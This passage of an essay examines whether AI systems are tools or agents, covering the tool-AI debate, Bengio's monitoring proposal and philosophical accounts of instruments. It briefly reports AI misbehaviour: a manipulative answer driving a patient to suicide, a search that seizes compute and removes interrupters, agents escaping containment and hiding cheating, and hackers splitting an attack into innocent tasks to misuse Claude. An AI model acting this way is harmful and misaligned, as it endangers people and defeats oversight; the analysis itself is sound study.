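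These cases depend on proof as much as on principle. A user who determined much of a work but cannot show it is, in practice, no better off than one who determined nothing. For this reason, Romano Law advises people who work with AI to keep their prompts, revisions and edits. Allen presumably has such records but chose to keep his prompts private, so we can learn little from his case about what 624 prompts can achieve.

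### When the controls change

The U.S. Copyright Office limited its argument to the technology Allen had used. In a footnote, it excluded the image models released in early 2025, which let a person revise a picture in plain English. A user of such a program can ask for a red dress and keep the room, the figures and the light more or less as they were, so the reply that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image would not apply.

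So whether an image generator determines the dress depends partly on the controls its developer provides. With the same opera in mind, Allen could determine much more of the picture in 2026 than he could in 2022, even though the program is no less capable. Classifying all image generators as tools or as agents would miss this, and the classification would go out of date with each release.

Better controls let the user foresee and overrule more, which is the subject of the criterion's fourth step, but they do not settle the question by themselves because many users will not use them. Someone who types a single sentence into the newer program and keeps the first picture has determined about as much of it as Allen had of his after his first prompt.

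## Google Maps and the tool AI debate

Midjourney produces a picture and does nothing further with it. Many people who worry about powerful AI would call it a tool for that reason alone, no matter how much of the picture it determined. They consider software an agent when it acts on its answers rather than only displaying them.

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) is the best-known argument for distinguishing tools from agents by who makes the choices. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people had repeatedly asked it to assess the Singularity Institute, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, and that this AI would pursue its goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. The institute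 therefore wanted to work out a goal that would be safe for such an AI to pursue. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the work. He thought it safer to build an AI with no goal of its own, which would leave all action to people.

### A route on a screen

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but its scoring doesn't depend on whether he follows the advice, so tricking him into following it wouldn't improve any route's score.

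Karnofsky located the difference between a tool and an agent in the last step of a program. Both begin by calculating which action would give the highest value of some quantity P, based on a fixed set of data D:

a* = the action a that maximises P(a, D)

A tool then displays a*, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky had sketched the idea a year earlier in an exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011). He believed programmers can separate calculating a* from carrying it out in nearly all software. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could just as easily have listed its best candidates with their scores. He saw no reason why a much more capable AI could not work the same way, and thought people should expect it to.

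Karnofsky responded to three objections. The first was that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The second was that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He would have the program recommend what to collect and leave the collecting to people, at least until they trusted it to act more freely. The third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that even if they did, anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals.

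### Who chose the roads

Someone driving to a wedding determines the destination and departure time, and may tell Google Maps to avoid tolls. The program determines the route, and the driver follows it. Under the authorship test, the route would be credited to the program, or perhaps to the engineers who decided how it scores routes. Karnofsky nevertheless calls Google Maps a tool, because his distinction depends only on who executes the plan, while the authorship test also depends on who determined it. In the fourfold classification, Google Maps is an adviser.

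The Google Maps example makes this disagreement look smaller than it is. Most drivers don't care which roads they take if they arrive on time, so the route is hardly a substantive choice for them. A motorcyclist on holiday may care about the route more than almost anything else. A family that lets a program pick the city they move to has handed over a very important choice, but Karnofsky's definition treats that program like the other two because it only displayed a name.

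Execution is still worth considering because carrying out a plan usually involves many smaller choices that the plan left open, and the person who makes them can also abandon the plan. If a self-driving taxi takes a passenger along the same roads as the driver, software has determined the route in both cases. But the driver also brakes for cyclists, notices that an underpass has flooded, and can turn back. In the taxi, the software makes those choices too.

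A person can also carry out an AI system's decisions without making any substantive choices. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its programmers, Aja Huang, placed its stones on the board. AlphaGo displayed its moves and a human carried them out, so it was a tool throughout the match on a literal reading of Karnofsky's last step. But the win is credited to AlphaGo rather than Huang because AlphaGo chose the moves.

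### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds reassuring in English but becomes much less so when someone tries to turn it into a program.

He began with how Google Maps calculates a route. It can't examine every possible route, so it needs shortcuts. A standard one, A* search, extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the distance left. Faster versions don't guarantee the best route. On harder problems the shortcuts matter more, and the answer depends on which options the program generates easily as well as how it scores them. A user who picks among three suggestions can't choose an option that the program never examined.

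Displaying an answer so that a person can check it is a bigger problem. If the chess program Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI designs a gene for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, you may not even be able to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky wrote that after a dozen such answers, you would be taking them on faith.

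If the designers required the plan to be understandable, the program would have to predict how the user would interpret each explanation and choose among explanations on that basis. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI's only action is to reply that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

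Whether this can happen depends on how the program scores plans. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion of the tool argument, distinguished between predicting what would happen if people carried out a plan and predicting what would happen if the program displayed it. Persuasive wording doesn't improve a plan's score under the first method, but under the second the program will favour whatever wording moves the reader.

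Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, is of the first kind, but commercial software needn't be. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. A researcher on the project said in 2019 that "we can really lead the users toward a different state", and called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system still only displays a list, from which users choose. It would count as a tool by Karnofsky's test, although its engineers trained it on how its recommendations affect users.

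Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions and waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how often software waits for their approval because they rarely notice the software that doesn't.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that he couldn't follow Google Maps' internal calculations either, but that the map on the screen let him understand its predictions. He proposed that a more powerful AI should print its plan by a fixed procedure and answer questions about the plan's effects. Yudkowsky answered that any plan has countless effects, so the program needs a way to identify the ones people care about. If a plan frees up storage by erasing everyone's music, a summary that leaves out the music is worse than useless, and a list of every effect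 would never end. They did not settle whether good interfaces can still make programs understandable as the programs become more capable. Today's language models explain their answers in fluent English, which is closer to what Karnofsky hoped for than Yudkowsky's examples would suggest. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, not by a fixed procedure, so the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

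### What approval is worth

The protein example suggests more generally that a person who can't evaluate a plan doesn't really choose it by approving it. Yudkowsky did not put it quite this way. He wrote that he had thought a good deal about what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in saying it precisely.

Some simple probability helps. Let b be the share of an AI's plans that are bad, d the chance that a reviewer rejects a bad plan, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects a good one. Among the plans that the reviewer approves, the share that are bad is

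b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If 5% of plans are bad, and the reviewer rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, about 0.6% of the approved plans are bad. A reviewer who can't tell good plans from bad rejects both at the same rate, so d equals f and the formula reduces to b. Then 5% of the approved plans are bad, the same as with no review, even if the reviewer rejects half of all plans. A company could estimate d by adding some plans with known faults to the review queue.

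Under this definition, a reviewer needn't understand how the AI found its answer. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm they are factors of a third, a computer can check a formal proof, and a laboratory can make a protein and see what it does. Approval means least when a plan's effects appear only after someone has carried it out, and those effects can't be undone. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that no plan people could check would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. That is a conjecture about which plans exist, and the protein example can't establish it.

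Reviewers may also get worse over time. Branwen expects people to check a program's answers less as they trust it more, and notes that the people OpenAI paid to rate answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong. Developers use such ratings to train their models, which can lower d by rewarding bad answers that reviewers fail to recognise.

Reviewing a plan competently doesn't make someone its author. Allen could judge whether he liked a picture, but the Copyright Office still found that he had not determined what was in it. Informed approval protects people from bad plans, but someone else may still have made the choices in the plans they approve.

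### When the search is the danger

In these examples, the harm comes after the program displays its answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Branwen quotes, that harm could come earlier, while the program is still searching.

A programmer gives the software a formal definition of success and leaves it to find a solution. If its methods are sophisticated enough, the software will also plan its search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. The plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. The software would take these steps while searching for an answer, so telling it only to display the result would not prevent them.

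Most searches carry no such risk. A* search works through road junctions and does not represent the person who could switch it off. The danger arises only when a program can reason about its own situation and has some means of changing it, such as a network connection. Karnofsky's fixed data set would remove many of those means, but the program could no longer look things up. Bostrom concluded that if a tool needs such powerful planning, it may be better to build the system openly as an agent, because the programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine its output.

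The usual way of applying the criterion could miss this danger. How a program searches is normally not a substantive choice, since the user cares only about the result. It becomes one when the search affects something outside the computer, and a user who looks only at the displayed answer may never learn of that effect.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes a less sinister way for a tool to become an agent. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that their money, energy and influence allow. The AI itself may be their most effective resource, so an honest answer may be to let it act. Armstrong wrote in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a tool works very well for finding a route between towns, but he thought an agent would be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments.

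### Why tools turn into agents

Branwen gives two reasons to expect tools to lose out to agents. The first is economic. People would rather arrive at their destination than get directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. Having a person approve each step also slows the work down, and the delay takes up a larger share of the total time as the software gets faster. If a program takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to review it, skipping the review saves about 8% of the time. If the program needs only one minute, skipping it saves 83%.

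In chess, the same pressure comes from quality of play. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to their programs and chose among the suggested moves. From around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes decided more and more games, including clicks on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings for the program to use. Players handed the choice of moves to their programs because they lost games when they kept it.

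Branwen's second reason is that agents can be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and computations learns more from the same resources. Suppose you want to find the temperature at which a new material melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures takes on the order of a thousand tests. If each test splits the remaining range in half, ten are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. Neural networks benefit in similar ways from choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which examples to learn from. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning from records of human games, and then better than any human by playing against itself.

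There is also a short proof, which Branwen calls trivial. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Most of these examples involve choices inside the machine. A network that selects which part of a photograph to examine closely is choosing how to do its own calculation, and someone who wants to know whether the photograph shows a cat won't care which part it selected. Similarly, AlphaGo played its practice games on a simulated board. The second argument therefore gives good reason to expect that powerful tools will contain the sort of planning that worried Bostrom, but much less reason to expect that they will need permission to send messages or spend money, except where learning requires real experiments.

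### The forecasts in late 2026

For a while, Karnofsky looked like the better forecaster, because the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 could discuss almost anything but mostly just displayed text. Developers then connected the same kind of model to software that carries out what it writes. By late 2026, AI systems routinely edit and run code, browse the web and operate other programs, often for hours at a time. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that an earlier prediction, that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, has not come true. Companies have kept using agents despite serious incidents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

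Branwen's economic argument has therefore held up well, although a great many people still ask chatbots questions and decide for themselves what to do with the answers.

Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. Many programming assistants show the user each command and wait for approval, but also have a setting that lets them run commands without asking. The model, and often the command, is the same in both modes. But requiring approval is a weak safeguard when the user can easily turn it off, especially if it interrupts them many times a day.

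The evidence on Branwen's second argument is more mixed. Language models got their broad knowledge mainly by predicting text that people had already written. This is fairly passive learning, and it worked better than one would expect from the argument. Since about 2024, however, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success, to make models better at mathematics and programming. The resulting models spend longer on harder problems and look things up as they go, which is much closer to what Branwen predicted.

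### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services instead of a general agent. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains that even AI research would work this way. Services might supply superhuman insights, but human researchers would still have to apply them and build something new. Someone could automate the whole process, but the review considers that an odd project that nobody would choose first.

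Drexler's proposal limits how far a machine's choices extend, whereas Karnofsky's limits what the machine does with them. Under Drexler's, a service could make every substantive choice within its own task, but people would still choose which tasks to set and how to combine the results.

Drexler accepts that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent. He hopes that by then people will have plenty of AI services to help contain it, such as ones that detect unusual behaviour or plan a response. His proposal is therefore less fragile than one that depends on everyone refraining from building such an agent.

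Bostrom had raised the main objection five years earlier. He argued that a modern economy contains too many kinds of work for anyone to write special software for each, and that the work would change before they finished, so software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Events have mostly supported his argument. A single language model can now translate, program and summarise, and leading laboratories have made automating their own research an explicit goal.

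Part of the idea survives in another form when a company gives a general model one narrow job and access only to the files and functions that the job requires. The model is capable of much more, so it is limited only by its permissions and how well they are enforced. If another AI assigns the jobs and combines the results, people have also given up the choice that Drexler wanted them to keep.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

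In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities. If asked about a new drug, the system might estimate a 3% chance of liver damage, without recommending for or against the drug.

The Scientist AI would leave people more of the substantive choice than Karnofsky's tool would. Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action but does not take it. The Scientist AI is supposed to estimate what is true, so people would also have to decide what they want and which risks to accept.

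Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (July 2026) reported on LawZero's formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe under stated assumptions. The safety case supports using a non-agentic AI to watch, judge and block the models that companies already run. This partly answers the economic objection, because a company could keep its agents and add a monitor.

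A monitor that blocks actions does more than display an answer. The simplest version would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. People would set the threshold, but the system would make each estimate and block the action itself. So under this criterion, the monitor would be an agent for the narrow but important choice of whether to block an action. That may be acceptable, since blocking an action usually does less damage than taking a bad one, although blocking an emergency repair could still be serious.

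The threshold is also hard to set because small risks add up. If an agent takes a million actions, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A monitor that considers each action separately could approve them all. Someone would have to limit the total risk, which requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities. People can test ordinary estimates by checking whether about 1% of the actions rated at a 1% risk turned out to be harmful, but they would again have to take the estimates on faith for catastrophes that have never happened.

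A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Another program could query it for the probability that each of a thousand actions would achieve some goal, then carry out the action most likely to succeed. This is Karnofsky's two-step procedure with execution as the last step. The combined system acts as if it has goals, even if the predictor has none of its own. Whether a Scientist AI stays non-agentic therefore depends partly on who has access to it and what they connect it to.

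### Control over action and over content

Karnofsky's line protects people's control over action, because a person who has to carry out a plan can also stop. This control matters most when events move quickly or mistakes are permanent. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed a large number of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm clearly should have been able to stop those trades sooner, regardless of who had determined them.

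The authorship test protects people's control over the content of their decisions, which they can lose even while driving the car themselves. Branwen points to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes every journey slower. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers have two routes into a city. Each route combines a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, with a narrow one, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly and everyone arrives in 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a very short link that lets drivers take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. At first this is much faster, so an app that gives each driver the quickest route will recommend it. Once all 4,000 drivers follow the advice, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who goes back to a wide road takes 85 minutes.

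Each driver chose a destination, saw the route and was free to ignore it, so the app was a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but no driver chose the traffic jam. The app's developer could restore the 65-minute journey by keeping drivers off the link, but each driver would then be passing up a road that looked faster. The developer makes that choice, and a driver who sees only one route on the screen can't tell that anyone has made it.

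## The carpenter's axe and the ship's lookout: philosophical accounts of an instrument

A tool in Karnofsky's sense leaves the action to a person, and a tool under the authorship test leaves the expressive choices to a person. Philosophers have usually defined an instrument instead by what moves it or whose purpose it serves, and some of the instruments they describe make many choices.

### The axe and the couch

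Thomas Aquinas worked out an influential account of instruments in the 1270s while answering a question about baptism. He believed that baptism gives a person grace, a share in God's own nature, and that only God can give it. This made the water's role hard to explain. In an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace*, he described the view that the water does nothing and is like a leaden coin that a man presents to receive a hundred pounds because the king has ordered the payment. Aquinas rejected the comparison because it would make the sacraments mere signs. He needed a kind of cause that contributes to an effect even though the effect belongs to something else.

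He therefore distinguished principal causes from instrumental ones. A principal cause works by the power of its own form, meaning the nature that makes it the kind of thing it is, and its effect resembles it. Fire makes things hot because it is hot. An instrumental cause works only because a principal cause moves it, and the effect resembles the principal cause. A couch resembles the design in the carpenter's mind, not the axe that cut the wood.

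Aquinas says that every instrument has two actions. The axe's own action is to cut, which it does because it is sharp. It also makes a couch by cutting, but only as the instrument of the carpenter's art.

The axe cuts the wood because it is sharp, but its sharpness doesn't determine what the carpenter makes. He could make the same couch with another sharp axe, or different furniture with the same axe by changing the design. So the axe's contribution is real and necessary, but it does not make the axe the principal cause. Sarony was considered the author of a portrait for much the same reason, even though its grain and tones came from the camera.

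AI systems fit the description of an instrument less well if we judge by what their products resemble. Suppose a chatbot writes to a landlord for a tenant. The letter asks for a new boiler, as the tenant wanted, but its tone, order and phrasing resemble those of the model's other letters, and the tenant didn't plan them. If an axe made couches in a recognisable style that no carpenter had planned, Aquinas would have had trouble calling it only an instrument.

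Aquinas would also have objected to dividing a result between its causes. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* he wrote that an effect comes wholly from the instrument and wholly from the principal cause, in different ways, rather than partly from each. The criterion does divide results, crediting the genre of Allen's picture to Allen and the dresses largely to Midjourney. This is defensible if the features could have varied separately, because one can then ask who decided each of them. Aquinas's description is more accurate when they could not, as with the cut and the shape of a couch leg.

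### The lookout and the steward

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle thought that something that makes choices can still be an instrument. An axe makes no choices, so it cannot show whether this is true. Aristotle's example is a ship's pilot, who has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. The lookout has to judge whether a dark patch in the water is a rock and when to shout, and the pilot depends on that judgement because he cannot see for himself. Aristotle also calls a slave the master's living instrument in the household.

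Aristotle then imagines instruments that do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the self-moving statues and tripods of legend. If shuttles could weave by themselves, he says, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters no slaves. A shuttle that anticipated the weaver's wishes would have to decide things the weaver had not yet decided, but Aristotle still calls it an instrument.

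Aristotle says that a master needs to know only how to order the work that the slave must know how to do. Masters who can afford it leave even the ordering to a steward and spend their time on philosophy or politics. A steward, who in Greece was often a slave himself, would decide what to buy, whom to put to which job and when to sell the oil. Judged by who makes the substantive choices, he is an agent for nearly everything that happens on the estate. On Aristotle's view, an enslaved steward is an instrument because he does all of this for the master.

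Aristotle's account seriously threatens the criterion. If a thing is an instrument because it serves someone else's end, it remains one however many substantive choices it makes, and who made them is irrelevant. A defender could reply that the master's choice that the estate should prosper is the most important and outweighs the rest, but the criterion doesn't weight choices. A more promising reply is that Aristotle's account is about whom the work is for, while the criterion is about who decides how the work is done. That is correct, but it means admitting that "tool" has a very old sense that the criterion leaves out.

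### Calling a person a tool

Aristotle knew that some people thought slavery unjust because it exists only by law and is contrary to nature, and that many jurists objected to the rule that prisoners of war belong to the victors. He answered that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves. His own text gives reasons to doubt this. He admits that nature often gives slaves the souls of free men, and a slave who can run an estate can plainly reason.

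The main objection is moral, because a slave has purposes of his own and the master overrides them by force. Immanuel Kant later gave the general principle its best-known form, that one must never treat a person merely as a means, because people set ends for themselves.

When Aristotle called a slave his master's instrument, he was describing how one person used another, with the law's support. The slave could still judge, plan and want things, so he was both an instrument and an agent. The criterion, by contrast, treats tool and agent as opposite ends of a scale. A person could become an instrument in Aristotle's sense overnight, by being on the losing side in a war, without any change in what he could do. For the same reason, we can infer little about how much an AI system decides from the fact that a company uses it for the company's own purposes.

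### The poisoned apple

Criminal lawyers also call people instruments, but they do so to excuse them. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, retells the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*. A man poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but his wife was innocent.

She was what lawyers call an innocent agent, a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime and who lacks the knowledge or capacity that guilt requires. In a textbook Krook quotes, the legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that the law treats such a person "as a puppet". In *Innocent Agency and Causation* (1992), Williams stresses that the instigator is not an accessory, because the innocent agent has committed no crime.

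American law has similar rules. Under the section *Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity* of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, a person is accountable if he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the forbidden act and has the state of mind that the crime requires. A jury instruction, Illinois Courts' *Defendant's Responsibility For Act Of Another* (2016), lists infancy, insanity and intoxication among the reasons the person who performed the act may not be responsible for it.

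None of these rules depends on how many choices the innocent agent made. A courier who doesn't know that his parcel contains a bomb is innocent even if he chose the route, the hour and the vehicle, while a courier who does know is guilty even if he followed directions at every corner. The main legal test is whether the courier understood what he was doing, but a textbook chapter, *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, applies the same rule to people who act under coercion. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint, for example, understands what is happening but is not free to refuse.

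Krook worries that AI systems could use people this way. Suppose a terrorist tricks an AI agent into planning an attack, and it hires strangers online to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a big match will take place and get tickets. Each errand is legal, and a person who does only one wouldn't learn its purpose. The hired people are then the instruments of a plan made by a program. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents post errands. In February 2026, one agent asked for somebody to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Some users call the site a scam.

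An AI system can also be in the unknowing courier's position. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. They had broken the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude analysed the targets, looked for weaknesses and extracted data with little human help. Judged by the choices it made, it was an agent for most of the operation. If it acted on the cover story, under the criminal law's test it would be closer to the wife with the apple.

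Whether a model understands anything in the legal sense is disputed, but part of the question can be tested by telling the system what is in the parcel and seeing whether it stops. A mail-sorting machine would carry on, but a system that refuses once it has the facts has at least some of the legally relevant capacity.

### The coasting car

Donald Davidson, whose work dominated the philosophy of action from the 1960s, held that a movement is an intentional action only if the right mental states caused it. For example, someone flips a switch because he wants light and believes that flipping the switch will provide it. But the right states can cause a movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally,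 because he had lost control of his hand.

Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) proposed a different account, which Di Nucci quotes and defends in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013). Frankfurt thought that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever came before. He first defined a broader class, purposive behaviour, as behaviour that adjusts to make up for interference, where the adjustment has a different explanation from the interference. When a gust of wind makes a cyclist wobble, for example, her sense of balance explains how she recovers.

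Frankfurt counted behaviour as action only when the agent guides it. When a person's pupils narrow in bright light, the adjustment is useful, but it is not the person's action, because a mechanism in the eye makes it. Frankfurt did not think such guidance requires much intellect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed that a spider crossing a table controls its own legs.

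In Frankfurt's best-known example, a car is coasting downhill and the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never touches the controls. The car is still moving under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and can do so fairly effectively. Di Nucci points out that guidance must be passive in this way, because if it were itself an action, Frankfurt would be explaining action in terms of action.

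A prompt is therefore not guidance by itself, because it comes before the behaviour. Someone who starts a coding agent and watches it work may be guiding it even if she types nothing more, but she isn't guiding it if she goes to bed, however carefully she wrote the prompt. This is why the criterion's fourth step should give weight to a right to cancel only when the person is in a position to use it, like the driver with a foot near the brake.

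While she sleeps, the agent rewrites code that fails a test and looks elsewhere for information when a web page won't load. These corrections make its behaviour purposive by Frankfurt's definition, but a thermostat's behaviour is purposive by that definition too. We can't decide whether the guidance belongs to the system or only to a mechanism inside it, like the one that narrows the pupil, without already knowing whether the system can act. Frankfurt could take for granted that people and spiders can.

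The prompt's one continuing role during the night is to help determine which results the system treats as failures, since its text remains among the model's inputs. Like the temperature setting on a thermostat, it defines what needs correcting but does none of the correcting.

### Triggers and wiring

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse has this effect and not another. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause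 is whatever somebody once did to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than to another appliance, such as the washing machine.

A prompt at first seems to be a trigger. "Answer my landlord" explains why a letter appeared that morning, while the model's training, which the developer carried out, explains why those three words lead to a courteous letter of three paragraphs. Aquinas's example of a lead coin works the same way. Presenting the coin triggered the payment, and it could do so because of the king's order.

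Other prompts are structuring causes. Suppose a shop owner instructs a customer-service chatbot to pass any refund request above $50 to the manager. Weeks later a customer asks for $80 and the chatbot passes the request on. The customer's message was the trigger, and the owner's instruction explains why the message had that effect. Ludwig notes that something is a structuring cause only relative to a particular effect, so we have to ask of each feature of a result whether the prompt explains why the result has it, or only why the system produced something.

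Frankfurt and Dretske would disagree about the shop owner if she was asleep when the customer wrote. Frankfurt would point out that she was not guiding the chatbot, and Dretske that she was the reason it did what it did. Dretske's answer is better for deciding who determined a choice, because people can make choices in advance, as Sarony did with Wilde's pose. Frankfurt's account is more useful for judging who was in control while someone or something carried the choice out.

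Dretske drew the distinction to show that beliefs help explain our movements even though nerve signals trigger them. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs only when a predator is near. If learning links that state to running because the state indicates a predator, then indicating predators has become the state's function, and Dretske counts the state as a belief. The animal acquired this link through its own experience, whereas a person set up the thermostat's. Trained AI models are somewhere in between, because they learn from examples and rewards but the developer chooses both.

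Ludwig thinks Dretske's theory of belief fails because the state already makes the animal run by the time it has its function, so the function cannot explain how it came to do so. He adds that beliefs are not tied to any one kind of behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, return the insult or plot against you, depending on what else I think and want. These objections count against Dretske's theory of belief, but not against his distinction between triggers and structuring causes.

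Another of Ludwig's objections matters more for AI. If we became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, and so had no history of learning, we would still explain what he did by his reasons. Companies run many copies of the same model, and a new copy is rather like that man. It compares restaurants as well as any earlier copy did. So to settle who chose the restaurant, we have to look at what the system did with the menus and reviews, not only at how it got its structure.

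### Purposes from outside

Some writers think that none of this makes an AI system an agent, because its purposes come from other people. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative course of action, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. In his view, AI systems are complex tools whose purposes are set from outside. When they appear to vary their behaviour freely, they are using random numbers that their developers built in. Engineers, he explains, originally called a system "autonomous" only because it had more flexibility about the means than an assembly line, where the designers fix both the goals and the means. People still determined the autonomous system's goals and rules.

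Parts of this argument no longer hold up well. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept an internal record of the position on the board. The point about random numbers is also weaker than it looks, since a system without them would still have to compare the restaurants to pick one.

The point about purposes is stronger, and Aristotle would have agreed with it. But people at work also pursue purposes that others have set, and we usually still think an architect makes decisions when the client has asked for a school. The architect can resign and has a life outside the job, which may be what Rehak means by requiring an intention of one's own. His account therefore shows that an AI system can lack purposes of its own, but it doesn't show that the system makes no choices in pursuing someone else's.

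Rehak also worries, on practical grounds, that talk of AI agents distracts people from the companies and authorities that deploy the systems. This is a good reason to hold those organisations responsible, but one can do that without denying that the system made the choices, just as a restaurant is responsible for what its chef decides to cook.

In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) place systems such as GPT-4 between a puppet, which moves only as the puppeteer moves it, and an actor, who interprets a role that someone else has written. They told GPT-4 to be a young human girl named Lily and then asked whether her home had a window. Lily described a street with old trees and a squirrel that behaved as if it owned the place. Sun and Gualeni had invented the girl but not the street or the squirrel. They still deny that such systems are authors, because they think authorship requires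 conscious choice.

### Matchboxes and levels of abstraction

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent by three conditions, none of which requires a mind or a purpose. An agent is interactive, meaning it and its surroundings can affect each other. It is autonomous, meaning it can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside. And it is adaptable, meaning its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

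Whether something meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. For example, Donald Michie built a machine in 1961 that played noughts and crosses. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random to get the next move, added beads of the same colours after a win and removed them after a loss. The machine is adaptable to an observer who sees only its moves, because it plays better over a series of games. It is not adaptable to an observer who can see the boxes, because the procedure for moving beads never changes.

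This makes agency a matter of degree and viewpoint, so calling something a fixed mechanism doesn't rule out that it is also an agent. Floridi and Sanders argue that the purpose of the inquiry determines the appropriate level, so people can't simply choose whichever level gives the answer they want. The criterion depends on a similar judgement about which choices are substantive.

However, their three conditions describe a system, not its part in a task. Michie's machine was equally adaptable whether or not its operator followed its moves, but the operator made the choices in the game only when he ignored them. Floridi and Sanders can therefore say which systems can be agents, but not whether a given user left the choices to one.

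### Tracking reasons

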